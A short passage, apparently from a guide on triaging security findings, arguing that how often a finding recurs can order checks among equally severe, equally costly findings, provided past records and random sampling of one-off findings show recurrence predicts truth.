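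Recurrence is still useful for deciding which findings to check first when they are about equally severe and take about the same effort to check. The password and private-key findings have the same *H* and the same *c*, so the more probable one should come first. A team with a backlog like IBM's could group its findings by severity and start each group with those that recur most. This helps only if recurring findings from that model and similar code have proved true more often than one-off findings in the past. To find out, the team has to record the result of every check and also check a random sample of one-off findings, including some that the rule would skip.
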